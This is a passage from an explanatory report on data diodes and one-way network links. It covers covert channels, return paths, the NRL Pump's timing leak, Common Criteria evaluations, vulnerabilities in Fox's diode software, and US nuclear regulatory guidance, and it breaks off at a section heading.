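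Simple formats combined with a small verified receiver can therefore remove most of the opportunities that Slammer and Witty used, if the owner can work with a narrow range of data. They help much less in an office that wants to import email attachments. NCSC's later guidance, *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), addresses this broader problem. It says that cross-domain security is "not just a single appliance" between two networks, and it assumes attackers who can exploit unknown flaws and combine several of them. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the agency now recommends a sequence of checks that builds confidence in data as it moves, and is phasing out its older designs for importing and exporting data. One of its reasons is that AI is helping attackers find weaknesses.

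### Secrets that leave through an outward link

An outward link spares the protected network these problems, but it can carry secrets out. The sending computer alone controls what is sent. Stevens presented this as an advantage because nobody outside can request a file, but the advantage is lost if hostile software has reached that computer some other way.

An owner can look for stolen files in the outgoing data, so a careful attacker will use a covert channel. Jones and Bowersox considered this for their election device, which publishes vote totals in short text records. Each record in their example has three named fields, for the precinct, the candidate and the number of votes. They adapted the format from XML, and the order of the fields doesn't affect their meaning. Three fields can appear in six orders, so a program that chooses the order can hide about 2.6 bits in each record while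 still publishing the correct totals. Leaking a 256-bit key would take 100 records, which their slow prototype could send in less than ten seconds.

An outward-only link can still leak a secret that lets an attacker forge data. Suppose an election computer sends out results through such a link and attaches a code to each record, calculated with a secret key, so that readers can check where the record came from. If the computer were corrupt and leaked the key, somebody outside could publish false results with valid codes. The leak would then compromise the integrity of the results, which the owner bought the link to protect.

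Jones and Bowersox responded by allowing only one way to write each record, its canonical form. A program can reject any record that deviates from this form, and an observer can check by eye because the records are short and unencrypted. They found the official canonical form for XML too loose because it does not control spaces outside the tags. Some parsers enforce the same strictness. *VUPER* mentions an earlier system, EverParse, that allows only one encoding for each value, but says this rule is hard to apply to UPER, which has to leave room for later extensions.

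The timing of the characters could also carry a message. Jones and Bowersox considered this a mild threat because most operating systems make such small delays hard to control or measure. They advised auditors to look for any code that varies the delays. That seems reasonable for an election computer whose code people can inspect, but it is less reassuring if the attacker has replaced part of the operating system.

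Even in a canonical form, the values can vary. If a plant reports a temperature to a tenth of a degree every second, hostile software can hide one bit in each reading by making the last digit odd or even. It could leak a 256-bit key in a little over four minutes, and the readings would look like normal sensor noise. Rounding to whole degrees would make the changes easier to notice, and if the plant sent one reading a minute, the leak would take more than four hours. Neither measure closes the channel completely, so anyone who lets useful data out has to accept that a compromised sender can hide a little more in it.

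### False readings

A compromised sender can also send false data. It might report a steady pressure while the real pressure rises, or report a nonexistent fault so that engineers shut down a healthy machine. The diode transmits false readings just as it does true ones. Staff inside the plant may be able to check the readings against other instruments, but a head office or grid operator that relies on the feed may not.

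An attacker can do much the same harm without ever reaching the protected network. NCSC advises plants to copy their historian, the database that records past readings, through a one-way link to a buffer zone between the plant and the business network, where other systems can consult the copy. This protects the original, as Stevens said it would, but people outside base their decisions on the copy, which sits on a less trusted network where an attacker may be able to change it. Those people may then phone the control room and ask for a change based on false information.

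An authentication code helps with the second attack but not the first, because a compromised computer will put a valid code on a false reading. The code can show that a reading has not changed since the plant's computer sent it, as long as the key stays secret and the people using the data check the code.

The attacker may also stop the data. Because nothing comes back, the sending computer cannot detect whether anyone is receiving it. Jones and Bowersox proposed repeating the election results continuously, so that a lost record would be sent again, and having administrators confirm on the outside that data was arriving. A plant could add a timestamp and a serial number to each message, and the receiving side could raise an alarm if the messages stopped, although this would not detect false data.

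Catching a false reading requires another source of the same information. Elections often have one, because polling stations print their totals and post them on the wall. Jones and Bowersox also suggested letting observers attach their own receiver to the light signal, so they could compare what the election computer sent with what the public website displayed. A plant could give an important sensor its own diode and compare its readings with the main feed. An attacker would then have to falsify both sets of readings consistently, which is harder if that sensor has no connection to the computers they have taken over.

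## How can a return path appear around a one-way link?

A data diode blocks return traffic only on its own fibre. If another route exists, an attacker can use it to take files out of a classified network whose diode only lets data in, or to send commands to a power station whose diode only lets data out. A second cable, a supplier's laptop or a helpful employee can provide that route even while the diode works perfectly.

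### A map with five points

*Multi-level models for data security in networks* (Logrippo, 2021) describes a network model that helps to find these routes. Each computer, network and person is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another wherever information can pass directly, whether through a cable, permission to read a file, a covert channel or a conversation. Information can travel from one point to another if a chain of arrows leads there. If chains run both ways between two points, Logrippo calls the points "data equivalent", because anything that one holds can end up at the other.

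The owner of an inward link has to trace every chain that starts in the protected network to see where its secrets could go. If the link points outward, the owner has to trace every chain that ends there to see who could affect the network.

Suppose a power station sends readings to its office through an outward link. The map has five points: the control system, the gateway's sending computer, the office network, a supplier's laptop and the operator. The gateway's receiving computer counts as part of the office network. There are six arrows:

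- The control system and the gateway computer exchange ordinary two-way traffic, which makes two arrows.
- The operator reads the control system's screens and gives it commands, which makes two more.
- The diode carries readings from the gateway computer to the office network.
- The supplier's laptop downloads manuals from the office network.

No chain leads from the office network to the control system, because no arrow leaves the laptop. Then the supplier visits the plant and plugs the laptop into a controller to update the controller's software. This adds one arrow, so a malicious file can now travel from the office network through the laptop to the control system. The results can come back out through the diode, so all five points are data equivalent. The table also shows what happens if the laptop is not plugged in but the operator starts acting on emails from the office.

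| Arrow added | What can affect the control system | What the office network can affect |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gateway computer, operator | Laptop |
| Laptop to control system | Gateway computer, operator, laptop, office network | Everything |
| Office network to operator | Gateway computer, operator, office network | Everything |

The map can exaggerate the danger. An arrow shows that information can pass, but not how much or how reliably. For example, an operator who reads an email is unlikely to type in a program attached to it. A chain of arrows is therefore worth investigating, but may not be a workable attack.

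The map can also miss a path if it shows only what is connected at one moment. If the laptop is in the office on Monday and at the plant on Tuesday, it could carry a file from one to the other, but a map of the live connections on either day would not show the complete path.

Several sensible decisions can combine to create a forbidden path. Gong and Qian give an example in *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*. At a research organisation, Alice supervises Bob and can read his files, but he cannot read hers. A corporation then buys the organisation, and the corporation's vice president for research, Charles, gets access to Alice's project papers. His secretary, Diana, can already read all his files. If somebody, perhaps without knowing about Alice, then lets Bob use Diana's filing cabinet, he can reach Alice's papers through Diana and Charles.

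### Two diodes in opposite directions

Manufacturers also sell return paths because customers ask for them. Plant operators may want to know that their data arrived, or to adjust equipment remotely. SERDP-ESTCP, a US defence programme for environmental and energy technology, warns that data diodes may not suit systems that need a two-way connection.

A second diode can provide a return path. Owl Cyber Defense (2020) describes its ReCon product as two data diodes in a single box that together allow two-way communication. Forcepoint, another security company, says its diode provides "absolutely strict physical separation" between networks, and in the same datasheet offers to configure it for two-way use.

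Two diodes installed in opposite directions between two networks let data flow both ways, even if neither diode can be reversed. The networks are then data equivalent, as they would be with an ordinary cable.

One critic called two-way diodes the wrong tool for industrial systems, arguing that most attacks are in the contents of network packets, so a device that forwards those contents gives no protection. Owl replied that its products use a "protocol break" instead of forwarding packets of TCP, the protocol behind most two-way internet traffic. In a protocol break, the connection ends on one side of the diode and a new one begins on the other.

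A protocol break stops attacks that depend on malformed packet headers or on a live connection between the two networks. But it must still deliver the contents for the link to be useful, so a well-formed command to open the wrong valve would get through. Owl also calls two-way diode communication the most secure way to share data from a plant with a less secure network. That claim is hard to accept, because a plant that only needs to share data can use one diode.

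A pair of diodes, one in each direction, can still be better than a firewall. The inward traffic has its own equipment, so the owner can put a strict checker there that accepts, say, only ten permitted settings for one pump. If the checker works, an attacker on the office network can only choose among those settings. But a cleverer attacker may find a mistake in the checker or in the owner's choice of settings.

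### The Pump's confirmations

The designers of the election diode rejected the US Naval Research Laboratory's Pump, which carries messages from an outside network into a classified one and sends back only confirmations that they arrived. The Pump therefore returns much less than a second diode would.

Kang and Moskowitz (1993) explain in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* why confirmations help the sender. Without them, the sending computer cannot determine when to delete its copy of a message or send it again. If the receiving computer crashes, the sender may keep transmitting and lose everything it sends.

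Confirmations can leak secrets even if they are all identical. Hostile software that controls the receiving computer on the classified network can confirm a message quickly to signal a zero or slowly to signal a one. An accomplice on the outside network only has to time the confirmations to read the signal.

The Pump makes this harder by placing a buffer between the two computers. It stores each incoming message, confirms it immediately, and delivers it when the receiver is ready. While the buffer has room, the timing of the confirmations reveals nothing about the receiver. But hostile software on the receiver can stop accepting messages until the buffer is full. The Pump then cannot store another message until the receiver takes one, so the receiver controls the timing of the confirmations again.

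Kang and Moskowitz calculated how much this could leak. Let t be the shortest time in which a confirmation can arrive, and suppose a delay of t signals a zero and a delay of 2t signals a one. The number of signals that fit into a given period is the sum of the numbers that fit into periods shorter by t and by 2t. This produces the Fibonacci sequence 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, which grows by a factor of about 1.618 for each extra t. The capacity is the base-2 logarithm of that factor, or about 0.69 bits per t. As the attacker adds delays of 3t, 4t and longer, the growth factor approaches 2, so the capacity approaches one bit per t.

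### Random delays

Kang and Moskowitz reduced the leak by adding a random delay to each confirmation. The Pump keeps a running average of how long the receiver took to accept recent messages, and sets the delays so that the sender waits about that long on average. An honest sender loses very little speed, because it could not stay ahead of the receiver for long anyway. Hostile software on the receiver has to accept messages slowly to fill the buffer, which raises the average and slows its later signals.

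The random delays follow an exponential distribution, which has no maximum. If the delays had a maximum, hostile software could wait longer than that before accepting a message, and the accomplice would know the delay was deliberate.

Kang and Moskowitz estimate that the leak is at most 1/(n × t) bits per second for a buffer that holds n messages, with t in seconds, provided the running average covers at least n messages. The table shows the results for a t of one millisecond.

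| Design | Estimated maximum leak | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer without random delays | 1,000 bits per second | 0.26 seconds |
| Random delays, room for 100 messages | 10 bits per second | 26 seconds |
| Random delays, room for 10,000 messages | 0.1 bits per second | 43 minutes |

The estimates for random delays are less certain than they look. Kang and Moskowitz considered three attacker strategies. They found one of them, in which the attacker signals by changing the running average itself, too complicated to analyse fully, and wrote only that "we feel" the limit still holds. Their argument also appears to count each slow signal as at most one bit, but an attacker who could choose among many delays might send several bits at once if the random noise did not hide them. They called the Pump "quasi-secure" and planned to tighten the analysis. Both were still studying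 the Pump's timing leak almost two decades later, when they co-authored a mathematical model of it with Gorantla, Kadloor and others (2012).

The network version of the Pump can leak in other ways. In *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump*, Kang, Moore and Moskowitz (1997) note that the Pump notifies the sender when a connection fails, so hostile software could signal to the sender by breaking connections on purpose. Their design sets a minimum time before anyone can reconnect and records connections that fail often. They estimate that each connection could leak roughly one bit per minimum reconnection time. With 20 connections and a ten-minute minimum, a 256-bit key would take a little over two hours to leak. They expected administrators to notice so many failures, which seems likely if someone checks the records.

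They also accepted that no device with realistic functions could eliminate every leak of this kind. The Pump's hardware can carry data in both directions, and its software controls what goes back. They planned to check that software with simulations, formal proofs and tests, but an attacker who took it over could ignore the random delays and send whole documents back.

### Management and support connections

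The Pump has a third connection, for an administrator's workstation that loads its settings and monitors its operation. Administrators list the programs that may use the Pump, because otherwise a hostile program outside the classified network could test which programs exist inside it. Kang and colleagues required the administrator to have clearance for classified data, so the workstation belongs on the classified side.

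Kang and colleagues suggested two ways of dividing the Pump's work between processors. In a three-processor version, the administrator's workstation would share a processor with connection requests from the outside network. In a two-processor version, it would share one with the classified network. The second arrangement looks safer because it keeps the administrator's traffic further from the outside network, although they did not compare the two on this point.

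A unidirectional gateway can have the same problem by accident. Companies like to monitor all their servers from one console, install updates from one place and check passwords against one directory. If the proxy hosts at both ends of the diode use any of these services, an attacker may be able to reach the inside host from the outside host through the shared server. Administration software can also have flaws, like the one disclosed in 2014 in a gateway made by the Dutch company Fox-IT. Even a cable added for convenience, like the one between Story and den Besten's test computers, can join the two sides.

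Whether a shared service creates a return path depends on the direction of its traffic. A radio clock that broadcasts the time to both networks can't relay messages between them because it receives no data from either. A time server that answers requests receives data from both networks, so an attacker who took control of it could pass messages between them.

An owner can often avoid a shared console by sending monitoring data through the diode. At a plant with an outward link, the inside host can report its temperature, errors and free disk space along with the plant's readings, and a console in the office can display them. Fixing a fault still requires somebody inside the plant, which is inconvenient, especially at night, so an owner might accept a supplier's offer of remote support. But a remote support connection that can change the inside host is a return path into the plant.

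### People who carry information back

Stevens advised owners to protect a diode physically against "reconfiguration or bypass". Someone with access to the room might move a plug, connect a second cable or replace the device with one that looks the same. A lock and a seal help against visitors, but not against someone who holds the key.

A supplier could also alter the device before delivery. If the diode has a send-only half and a receive-only half, the supplier would have to change both to create a return path through the fibre. That is harder if the two halves come from different companies. An owner who builds a diode from ordinary converters can buy them from a shop that does not know what they are for, which makes that owner difficult to target. Buying this way does not protect against a manufacturer that alters every unit.

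A well-meaning person can also be a return path. Stevens was right to keep his list of missing files off any electronic return route, but someone still carries that list back to the sender. Hostile software on the classified network could encode a message by falsely reporting certain files as missing, and an accomplice outside could read it by watching which files the sender transmits again.

Suppose the outside network sends 1,000 files a day and about three normally go missing. Hostile software can choose any three to report. There are about 166 million possible lists, so each list can carry about 27 bits, and ten lists would be enough to leak a 256-bit key. The person carrying the lists would see three ordinary serial numbers each day and have no reason to be suspicious.

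The owner can shrink this channel by limiting what the person may say. If the only permitted request is to send the whole day's files again, each day's message carries at most one bit, and transmitting the key would take more than eight months. Sending everything twice would avoid many of the requests but halve the amount of new data the link can carry.

Portable storage can carry much more data. Jones and Bowersox point out that a USB stick can infect an election computer each time somebody brings it back from an outside machine. They considered paper and recordable CDs safe for exporting results if nobody reuses them, but thought many election offices would find this rule so cumbersome that they would break it.

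A diode can sometimes remove the need for site visits. SERDP-ESTCP describes energy projects in which people travel to a site to collect hard drives of performance data, which may be six months old when someone reads it. A continuous feed through a diode could replace these trips for less than one trip costs. It would also remove the risk of a visitor bringing an infected drive, as long as the visits stop.

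### Messages that persuade an operator

An attacker can also get a person to carry out an instruction. If a false reading in the office leads an engineer to phone the control room, and the operator slows down a healthy pump, information has travelled from the office network to the control system through two people trying to do their jobs.

This path carries only a few words at a time, but that can be enough to stop a machine. Unlike a cable, the operator can refuse a request. Before acting, they can look at the pump's own display, call the engineer back on a known number, or ask a colleague to approve the change. These checks work best against requests that look strange, so a skilled attacker will try to make the request look routine. AI systems may make this kind of persuasion easier.

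Banning all calls between the office and the control room would remove this return path, but it could also stop somebody from reporting a real emergency, so few plants would accept a ban. A more realistic rule is that no message from outside can justify a dangerous change unless an instrument inside the plant confirms the reason for it.

### Searching for a real case

Elkins built a wireless return path as a demonstration, and so did Gleeson and Donovan. No public inspection finding or incident report appears to describe anyone bypassing a diode at a working installation, or an owner installing one wrongly.

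The closest thing to such a claim comes from a vendor, Sasa Software, whose *Avoiding Data Diode Disasters* warns that attackers can exploit badly configured diodes. It also brings up the Shadow Brokers, a group that leaked hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency. Public accounts of that breach do not appear to mention a data diode, so it is weak support for the warning.

Nuclear power stations would be a good place to look for real faults in diodes, since many of them use diodes and government inspectors visit them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported 64 findings from its security inspections in 2025. Most were of very low significance, and two led to stronger enforcement action. The findings cover all kinds of security, including access control, and the NRC does not publish their details, so the public cannot tell whether any of them concerned a diode.

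Cybersecurity inspections produced about 15 low-level violations per 1,000 hours, compared with one to five for other inspections, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Cybersecurity Inspection Insights* (2023). The institute, which represents the industry, suggested that part of the difference came from how inspectors classify minor problems. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Cybersecurity Inspection Program* later concluded that the programme's guidance "lacks clarity", which makes it harder to know what a clean inspection means.

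Owners can also be wrong about their own networks. Jones and Bowersox write that many election officials deny that their counting computers have any connection to a public network, which is hard to believe if those computers supply up-to-date results to a public server. In one system, the data left by a route so convoluted that they described it as "security through extreme obscurity".

### Finding return paths and using them

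Defenders of data diodes can reply that these are installation faults that a competent inspector can find. The check is easy once there is a map of the connections. Gong and Qian proved that a computer can check a set of connections for forbidden chains in a number of steps that grows no faster than the cube of the number of points. For a plant with 1,000 points, this is about a billion basic steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

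Deciding which connections to remove can be much harder. Gong and Qian showed that finding the largest safe set of new connections is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A diode's owner rarely needs the largest set. Gong and Qian also describe a simple method of adding connections one at a time, checking the map after each, and rejecting any that would create a forbidden chain. A plant could do this whenever a supplier asks for access.

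Drawing a complete map is the difficult part. An inspector can trace cables, open cabinets, list the accounts on each proxy host and ask staff how they move files. Radio links and hidden components are harder to find. Staff may also leave out a shortcut that breaks the rules, particularly if it saves them time. An inspector may learn more about these shortcuts by watching people work for a week than by reading the network diagram.

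The diode also makes an attack harder even if the map is incomplete. Without it, someone on the other side of the world could send commands to the plant and see the results within a second. An attacker facing a diode may instead have to recruit an employee, hide a device in the building, or infect a laptop and wait. If the only way in is the laptop of a supplier who visits every three months, an attacker who makes a mistake has to wait three months to correct it. The attacker might see the mistake in the plant's readings the same day, but the owner would also have the rest of the three months to notice it there.

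## What do certificates and regulators vouch for?

Few owners can take a data diode apart and judge its circuits, so most rely on other people's checks. Independent laboratories evaluate individual products and regulators advise plants on how to use them, but both vouch for less than a buyer might assume.

### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products. The manufacturer first writes a "security target", which lists the threats the product should stop, the properties it should have and the conditions the customer has to provide. The security target also defines the "target of evaluation", the exact parts that the evaluators will examine. The certificate doesn't cover any other parts, even if they come in the same box.

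A laboratory then checks the manufacturer's evidence and tests the product, and a certification body reviews the result. The version history in *Security Target OPSWAT NetWall Optical Diode* (Fernández Otero, 2024) illustrates the process. OPSWAT wrote the first draft in April 2023 and amended it after each of three rounds of analysis. It updated the assumptions in April 2024 and made the certification body's final changes that May. The manufacturer proposes both the claims and the assumptions behind them, though the evaluators can object.

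The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means the evaluators check the claims more thoroughly, not that the product does more. A device can therefore reach EAL7 for a very narrow claim. Such a claim about a simple device is much easier to check at that level than a broad claim about a large program.

### What Fox claims for its hardware

Fox Crypto, a Dutch company in the Fox-IT group, sells a data diode with a security target written for EAL7. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) describes an aluminium box with three ports, for power, the sending network and the receiving network. The evaluation covers only this box. It contains no software, firmware, programmable chips or memory, so it has no settings for an attacker to change.

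Light from the sending network enters the box and strikes a photocell, which produces an electrical signal. This signal drives a light source that sends the data down a single fibre to the receiving network. The receiving-side port has no sensor. The sending-side port has two fibres and works in both directions, so the box itself supplies the returning light that Stevens got from a third transceiver.

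Fox's security target lists one threat, that a person or program on the receiving side sends data back through the box. This could leak secrets from the receiving network or tamper with the sending network. The rule that counters this threat allows information to flow only from the sending side to the receiving side. Fox does not claim that the incoming data is harmless or that it will arrive.

At EAL7, Fox has to supply a formal model of this rule, written in mathematical notation, and a formal description of the high-level design. It also has to show how the finished device corresponds to the design. The evaluators, from the laboratory Riscure, have to repeat all the testing and search methodically for weaknesses. Fox set out to meet these requirements. The public document does not include the model.

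The mathematics is probably easy, since the model has only two parties and one rule. Checking that the model matches the circuit is more valuable. For example, Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh write that the port on the receiving side is incapable of input. LEDs can detect light, so whether this is true depends on the circuit behind the light source, which an evaluator with the full design can check.

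### What the customer has to ensure

Fox's claims hold only if the customer meets three conditions:

- The two networks have no connection except this diode, or several of them that all point the same way.
- The customer stores and operates the diode under the stricter of the two networks' security rules.
- Nobody can use the receiving network to control the diode's power supply.

The condition about power prevents a cruder leak than the voltage changes that Giechaskiel and colleagues measured. Suppose the diode is plugged into a power strip that staff can switch on and off from the receiving network. Hostile software on that network could cut the power, and the light shining back at the sending computer would go out. An accomplice on the sending side could read the interruptions as a message. If each one took ten seconds and carried one bit, a 256-bit key would leak in about 43 minutes.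 The box can run on either of its two power inputs, so if an installation uses both, the attacker would have to control both.

The condition about other connections is the hardest to meet. The evaluation covers only the link, so the customer has to find and eliminate every other return path, such as a supplier's laptop, a shared management server or a forgotten modem. The condition also forbids installing two of these diodes in opposite directions, even though each would still work as Fox claims.

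Customers must also follow the installation manual exactly, or the security claims no longer hold. The manual explains how to identify and accept a genuine unit. Fox sends it electronically, separately from the device, presumably so that someone who intercepts the parcel cannot also replace the instructions for checking it.

### OPSWAT's wider target

OPSWAT drew the boundary of its target very differently. Fernández Otero calls the target "a software component" of the larger product, which is a little misleading because the target also includes the optical modules that OPSWAT modified to work in one direction. The software consists of two programs on Linux computers, one that prepares data for the fibre and one that rebuilds it on the far side.

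| | Fox hardware diode | OPSWAT NetWall Optical Diode |
|---|---|---|
| Level | EAL7, with additions | EAL4, with additions |
| Inside the target | One box with no software | Sending and receiving programs, one-way optical modules |
| Outside the target | Proxy hosts and all their software | Web interface, settings database, network cards, fibre cable, and software that handles industrial protocols |
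| Formal model | Required | Not required |
| Independent testing | Complete | A sample |
| Search for weaknesses | Advanced and methodical | Advanced and methodical |
| Conditions about people and places | Secure storage and operation | Secure site, and no malicious staff among those with physical access |

A buyer cannot choose between these products by comparing the two levels. OPSWAT's evaluation was less demanding, but it covered a program that receives data from another network, where many attacks would arrive. Fox's evaluators had no such program to examine. Neither evaluation covered the software that interprets industrial protocols.

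Software also creates a problem with updates, which the Fox box avoids because it has nothing to update. OPSWAT's evaluation covers version 1.0.1, which customers can identify by a checksum. If OPSWAT later fixes a flaw, the evaluators will not have examined the repaired version, so an owner may have to choose between the evaluated version and the safer one.

OPSWAT claims more than Fox does about attacks in the permitted direction. Its list of threats includes an attacker on the sending network compromising a computer on the receiving one. Fernández Otero answers that one-way flow "mitigates the majority of attacks" because most of them need feedback. Slammer and Witty needed none, so the lack of feedback is a much weaker defence than the missing return hardware, although the same table lists both. OPSWAT is more candid in its marketing, where *Into the Breach* says that a malicious payload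 in a trusted file crosses a diode "as cleanly as legitimate data". The company also sells software for inspecting files, which gives it a reason to point this out.

Evaluators searched both products for weaknesses at the same grade. Fernández Otero explains that this grade confirms resistance to attackers with "High attack potential". The test is demanding, but its result depends on which attacks the evaluators thought to try. Only the formal part of Fox's evaluation covers every possible input, and only for the model of the product.

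### A tricked administrator in 2014

The Fox diode normally comes with proxy hosts, whose software has had serious flaws. Tudor Enache, of the security company HelpAG, found one in the web page administrators used to configure the hosts.

The attack relied on a browser already logged in to that page. If an administrator opened a malicious HTML file, the file could make the browser send commands to the proxy host, which treated them as the administrator's own. According to *Fox DataDiode Proxy Server CSRF Vulnerability* (2014), an advisory from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, an attacker could add and delete administrators, gain control of the proxy host on their own side of the diode, and then stop the flow of data. The diode was "not affected", and any data still flowing would go in its usual direction.

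CISA gave the flaw a severity score of 4.3 out of 10, partly because an attacker had to trick an administrator first. CISA also counted a partial loss of availability and no loss of integrity, which seems too lenient. Someone who administers the proxy host on the sending side of an inward link may be able to change the data before it crosses, and someone who controls the receiving side of an outward link may be able to show the office false readings. Neither attack would require data to cross the link backwards.

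Fox-IT fixed the flaw in version 1.7.2. Customers had to reinstall the software, and Fox-IT advised them to change all their passwords.

### A crash and a takeover in 2022

Ianis Bernard of NATO reported two further flaws in July 2022. Both affected versions up to 3.4.3 of the software that runs alongside the diode, and an attacker could exploit either one without anyone on the receiving side clicking on anything.

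The first flaw was in the code that reads incoming packets. A specially made packet could make the program divide by zero, which crashed the receiving side. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-47525* (2023), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates its severity at 7.5 out of 10. CISA assessed the flaw in January 2025 and recorded no known exploitation, according to GCVE's *CVE-2022-47525* (2023).

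The second flaw involved file names. A program that receives files should save them all in one folder, but a file name can include a path that leads out of that folder and into another. The Fox software did not check for this properly, so an attacker could write a file elsewhere on the receiving computer, for example in a place from which the computer would later run it. NVD's *CVE-2022-47526* (2023), the US government's entry for the flaw, says this could let a remote attacker run code with the permissions of the receiving software. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-47526* (2023) lists its severity as 9.8 out of 10, or "critical".

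NCC Group, Fox-IT's parent company, responded in its *Software Vulnerability Report* (2023) that the file-name flaw mattered only if the customer had enabled file transfers, and that version 3.4.4 fixed both problems. It also said that "in no scenario any form of data leakage would have been possible". The company claimed to have finished the fixes less than a month after being told of the problems, but its own dates, 13 July and 26 August, are more than six weeks apart.

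A critical vulnerability rating and a promise that nothing leaked can both be correct. The rating measures how easily an attacker can reach the vulnerable computer and how much they can do to it. If the link only carries data inward, an outside attacker could use the vulnerability to take over the receiving computer and delete its files, but could not get any documents out through the diode.

NCC Group's "no scenario" is too broad, however, and is safe only as a claim about leaks through the diode itself. On an outward link, the receiving computer is usually on an office network with its own internet connection. Hostile software that reached it through the diode could send the office's files out over that connection. An inward link could also have a return path elsewhere.

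These flaws don't contradict the EAL7 claim, because the evaluation never covered the software, but they do affect how much assurance the claim gives a buyer. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh give file transfer, email and software updates as example uses of the diode, and all of these need software on both sides. A customer who used the product for files, as Fox suggests, could have connected a diode evaluated at the highest level to a receiving computer with a critical flaw.

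### One-way links in US nuclear guidance

Since 2009, the NRC has required nuclear power plants to protect the digital systems that matter to safety, security and emergency response. Plants typically base their plans on the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 or an alternative, according to the commission's internal auditor, NRC OIG (2026). The guide describes one acceptable way to meet the requirement, and plants may propose others.

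NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), a draft of the guide's second edition, presents a plant as five nested levels. Systems important to safety and security belong in the innermost, Level 4. Data may flow only outwards from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. Where a plant needs one-way flow, NRC's staff prefer hardware with a transmitter on the more secure side and a receiver on the other.

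The draft also allows exceptions, in which a system at a lower level may start a connection to a critical one at a higher level if the plant fully justifies this and analyses the risk. At a boundary with a diode, such a connection would need a separate route, so a plant that used Fox's diode there would no longer meet Fox's condition that the two networks have no other connection.

NRC staff state that a data diode alone does not provide adequate protection. Attackers can bypass it through suppliers, portable media, wireless signals and people with physical access. Plants also need ways to detect an unauthorised change to a critical system, limit its effects and restore normal operation before the change does harm. Even a system with no data connections needs the same care as a connected one, since somebody may plug in an infected drive or a device with a radio.

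Software updates show why the other controls matter. An outward diode blocks updates from outside, so a person has to bring them in. Under the draft, plants should ensure that an update contains no known malware and that nobody has altered it on the way. These checks are sensible, but new malware would pass the first, and an update that an attacker had altered at the supplier before shipping would pass the second.

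The draft also gives inspectors a practical way to map the connections, as Logrippo's method requires. They start at each critical device and trace every cable to its end, and they can electrically test any cable they cannot follow by eye. They then look at what else the device depends on, including electrical power, ventilation and fire suppression. They must explain any connection that is missing from the records.

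### Measures that need no action

In March 2026, the NRC issued a separate guide for plants licensed under its new rules, which cover a wider range of reactor designs. Three months later it proposed a revision, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), which would extend the guide to plants licensed under the older rules.

The revision distinguishes passive measures, which work without anyone or anything having to act, from active ones, which depend on a person or system doing something in time. A diode is passive because it has no parts that can carry return traffic, so it still blocks that traffic if the power fails. An alarm is active because it helps only if somebody responds before the attack succeeds.

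Sandia, where Nilsen built his one-way link, has helped to shape this approach. Rowland, a Sandia engineer, was the lead author of the draft of the NRC's guide, according to *Cybersecurity Regulations, Design and Licensing* (Rowland, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026). Sandia's *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium Fast Reactors* (2026) sorts a reactor's systems into security zones by the importance of their functions. It recommends starting this early in the design, when it is presumably still easy to decide that a zone will never need incoming data.

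The distinction matters most in the second of the NRC's three stages of analysis. The first stage is a search for accidents or break-ins that a cyberattack could cause or assist. In the second, the plant has to assume that an attacker who gains access to a system succeeds immediately, in whatever way advances the attack. The plant can therefore take no credit for passwords, virus scanners or alert operators. It can take credit only for measures that deny access without any action by staff or by a digital system. The draft's examples are a ban on wireless equipment, a location that nobody can reach, and a data diode.

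This comes close to a guarantee that holds however intelligent the attacker is, because the NRC assumes that any attacker with access has enough skill. That assumption doesn't extend to the diode itself, which could arrive from the supplier with a hidden fault, so in the draft the NRC asks plants to pay special attention to where such equipment comes from.

If the attacker still has a way in, the plant adds active controls in the third stage. It must then consider how attackers work, and the draft suggests covering all credible attacks derived from publicly disclosed ones. An attacker who invents a new method could therefore defeat these controls, but the method would not help against a sound passive measure from the second stage.

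### A reactor with a helium leak

The draft works through an example in which a helium-cooled reactor starts to leak helium by chance and an attacker tries to make the accident worse. Four functions stand in the attacker's way, and the analysis considers four ways of reaching each one.

| Function | Physical access | Wired network | Wireless | Portable media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and isolating the leak | Equipment out of reach during operation | Data diode | Banned | Out of reach during operation, but needs controls during maintenance |
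| Operators' control system | Open to attack from the control centre | Needs two-way traffic, so monitoring instead of a diode | Banned | Blocked ports, with monitoring |
| Emergency shutdown | Locked compartment | Data diode | Banned | Locked compartment |
| Forced cooling | Controlled access to the building | Needs two-way traffic, so monitoring instead of a diode | Banned | Blocked ports, with monitoring |

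Only the emergency shutdown passes. Each of the other three functions has at least one route that is open or needs further controls. A diode protects the leak-isolation equipment as well, but maintenance workers can still reach it with portable media. The operators' controls and the forced cooling cannot use a diode because operators need to send commands and see the results.

The draft is inconsistent about how much the diode achieves. Its main text gives a one-way link as an example of eliminating a route, while its worked example says only that the diode "mitigates" the wired route. The second description is more accurate, because a diode stops attacks from the network at the other end but not from another computer on the same side. The example also leaves out attacks through suppliers, which the NRC covers separately.

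In another example, a physical limit protects a reactor after an attacker has got in. The attacker falsifies a sensor reading so that the steam appears too cool. The control system responds by pumping helium through the core faster, which cools the fuel. In this type of reactor, cooler fuel speeds up the nuclear reaction, so the power rises although nobody has asked for more. The draft suggests limiting how quickly the pump can change speed. This would slow the rise in power and give an operator or another safety system time to respond, though it would not prevent the attack.

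Diodes may be harder to use at some new reactors, because their owners want to operate them remotely. A diode that only lets data out would block a remote operator's commands as well as an attacker's. The draft allows remote control only if it gives an attacker no route at any stage of a dangerous scenario.

These rules may change. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes to reduce the burden of regulation "where appropriate" while keeping plants adequately secure. The June draft and a new draft of Regulatory Guide 5.71 accompany the proposal, and NRC says its drafts are not final staff positions.

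### What the agencies trust the link to do

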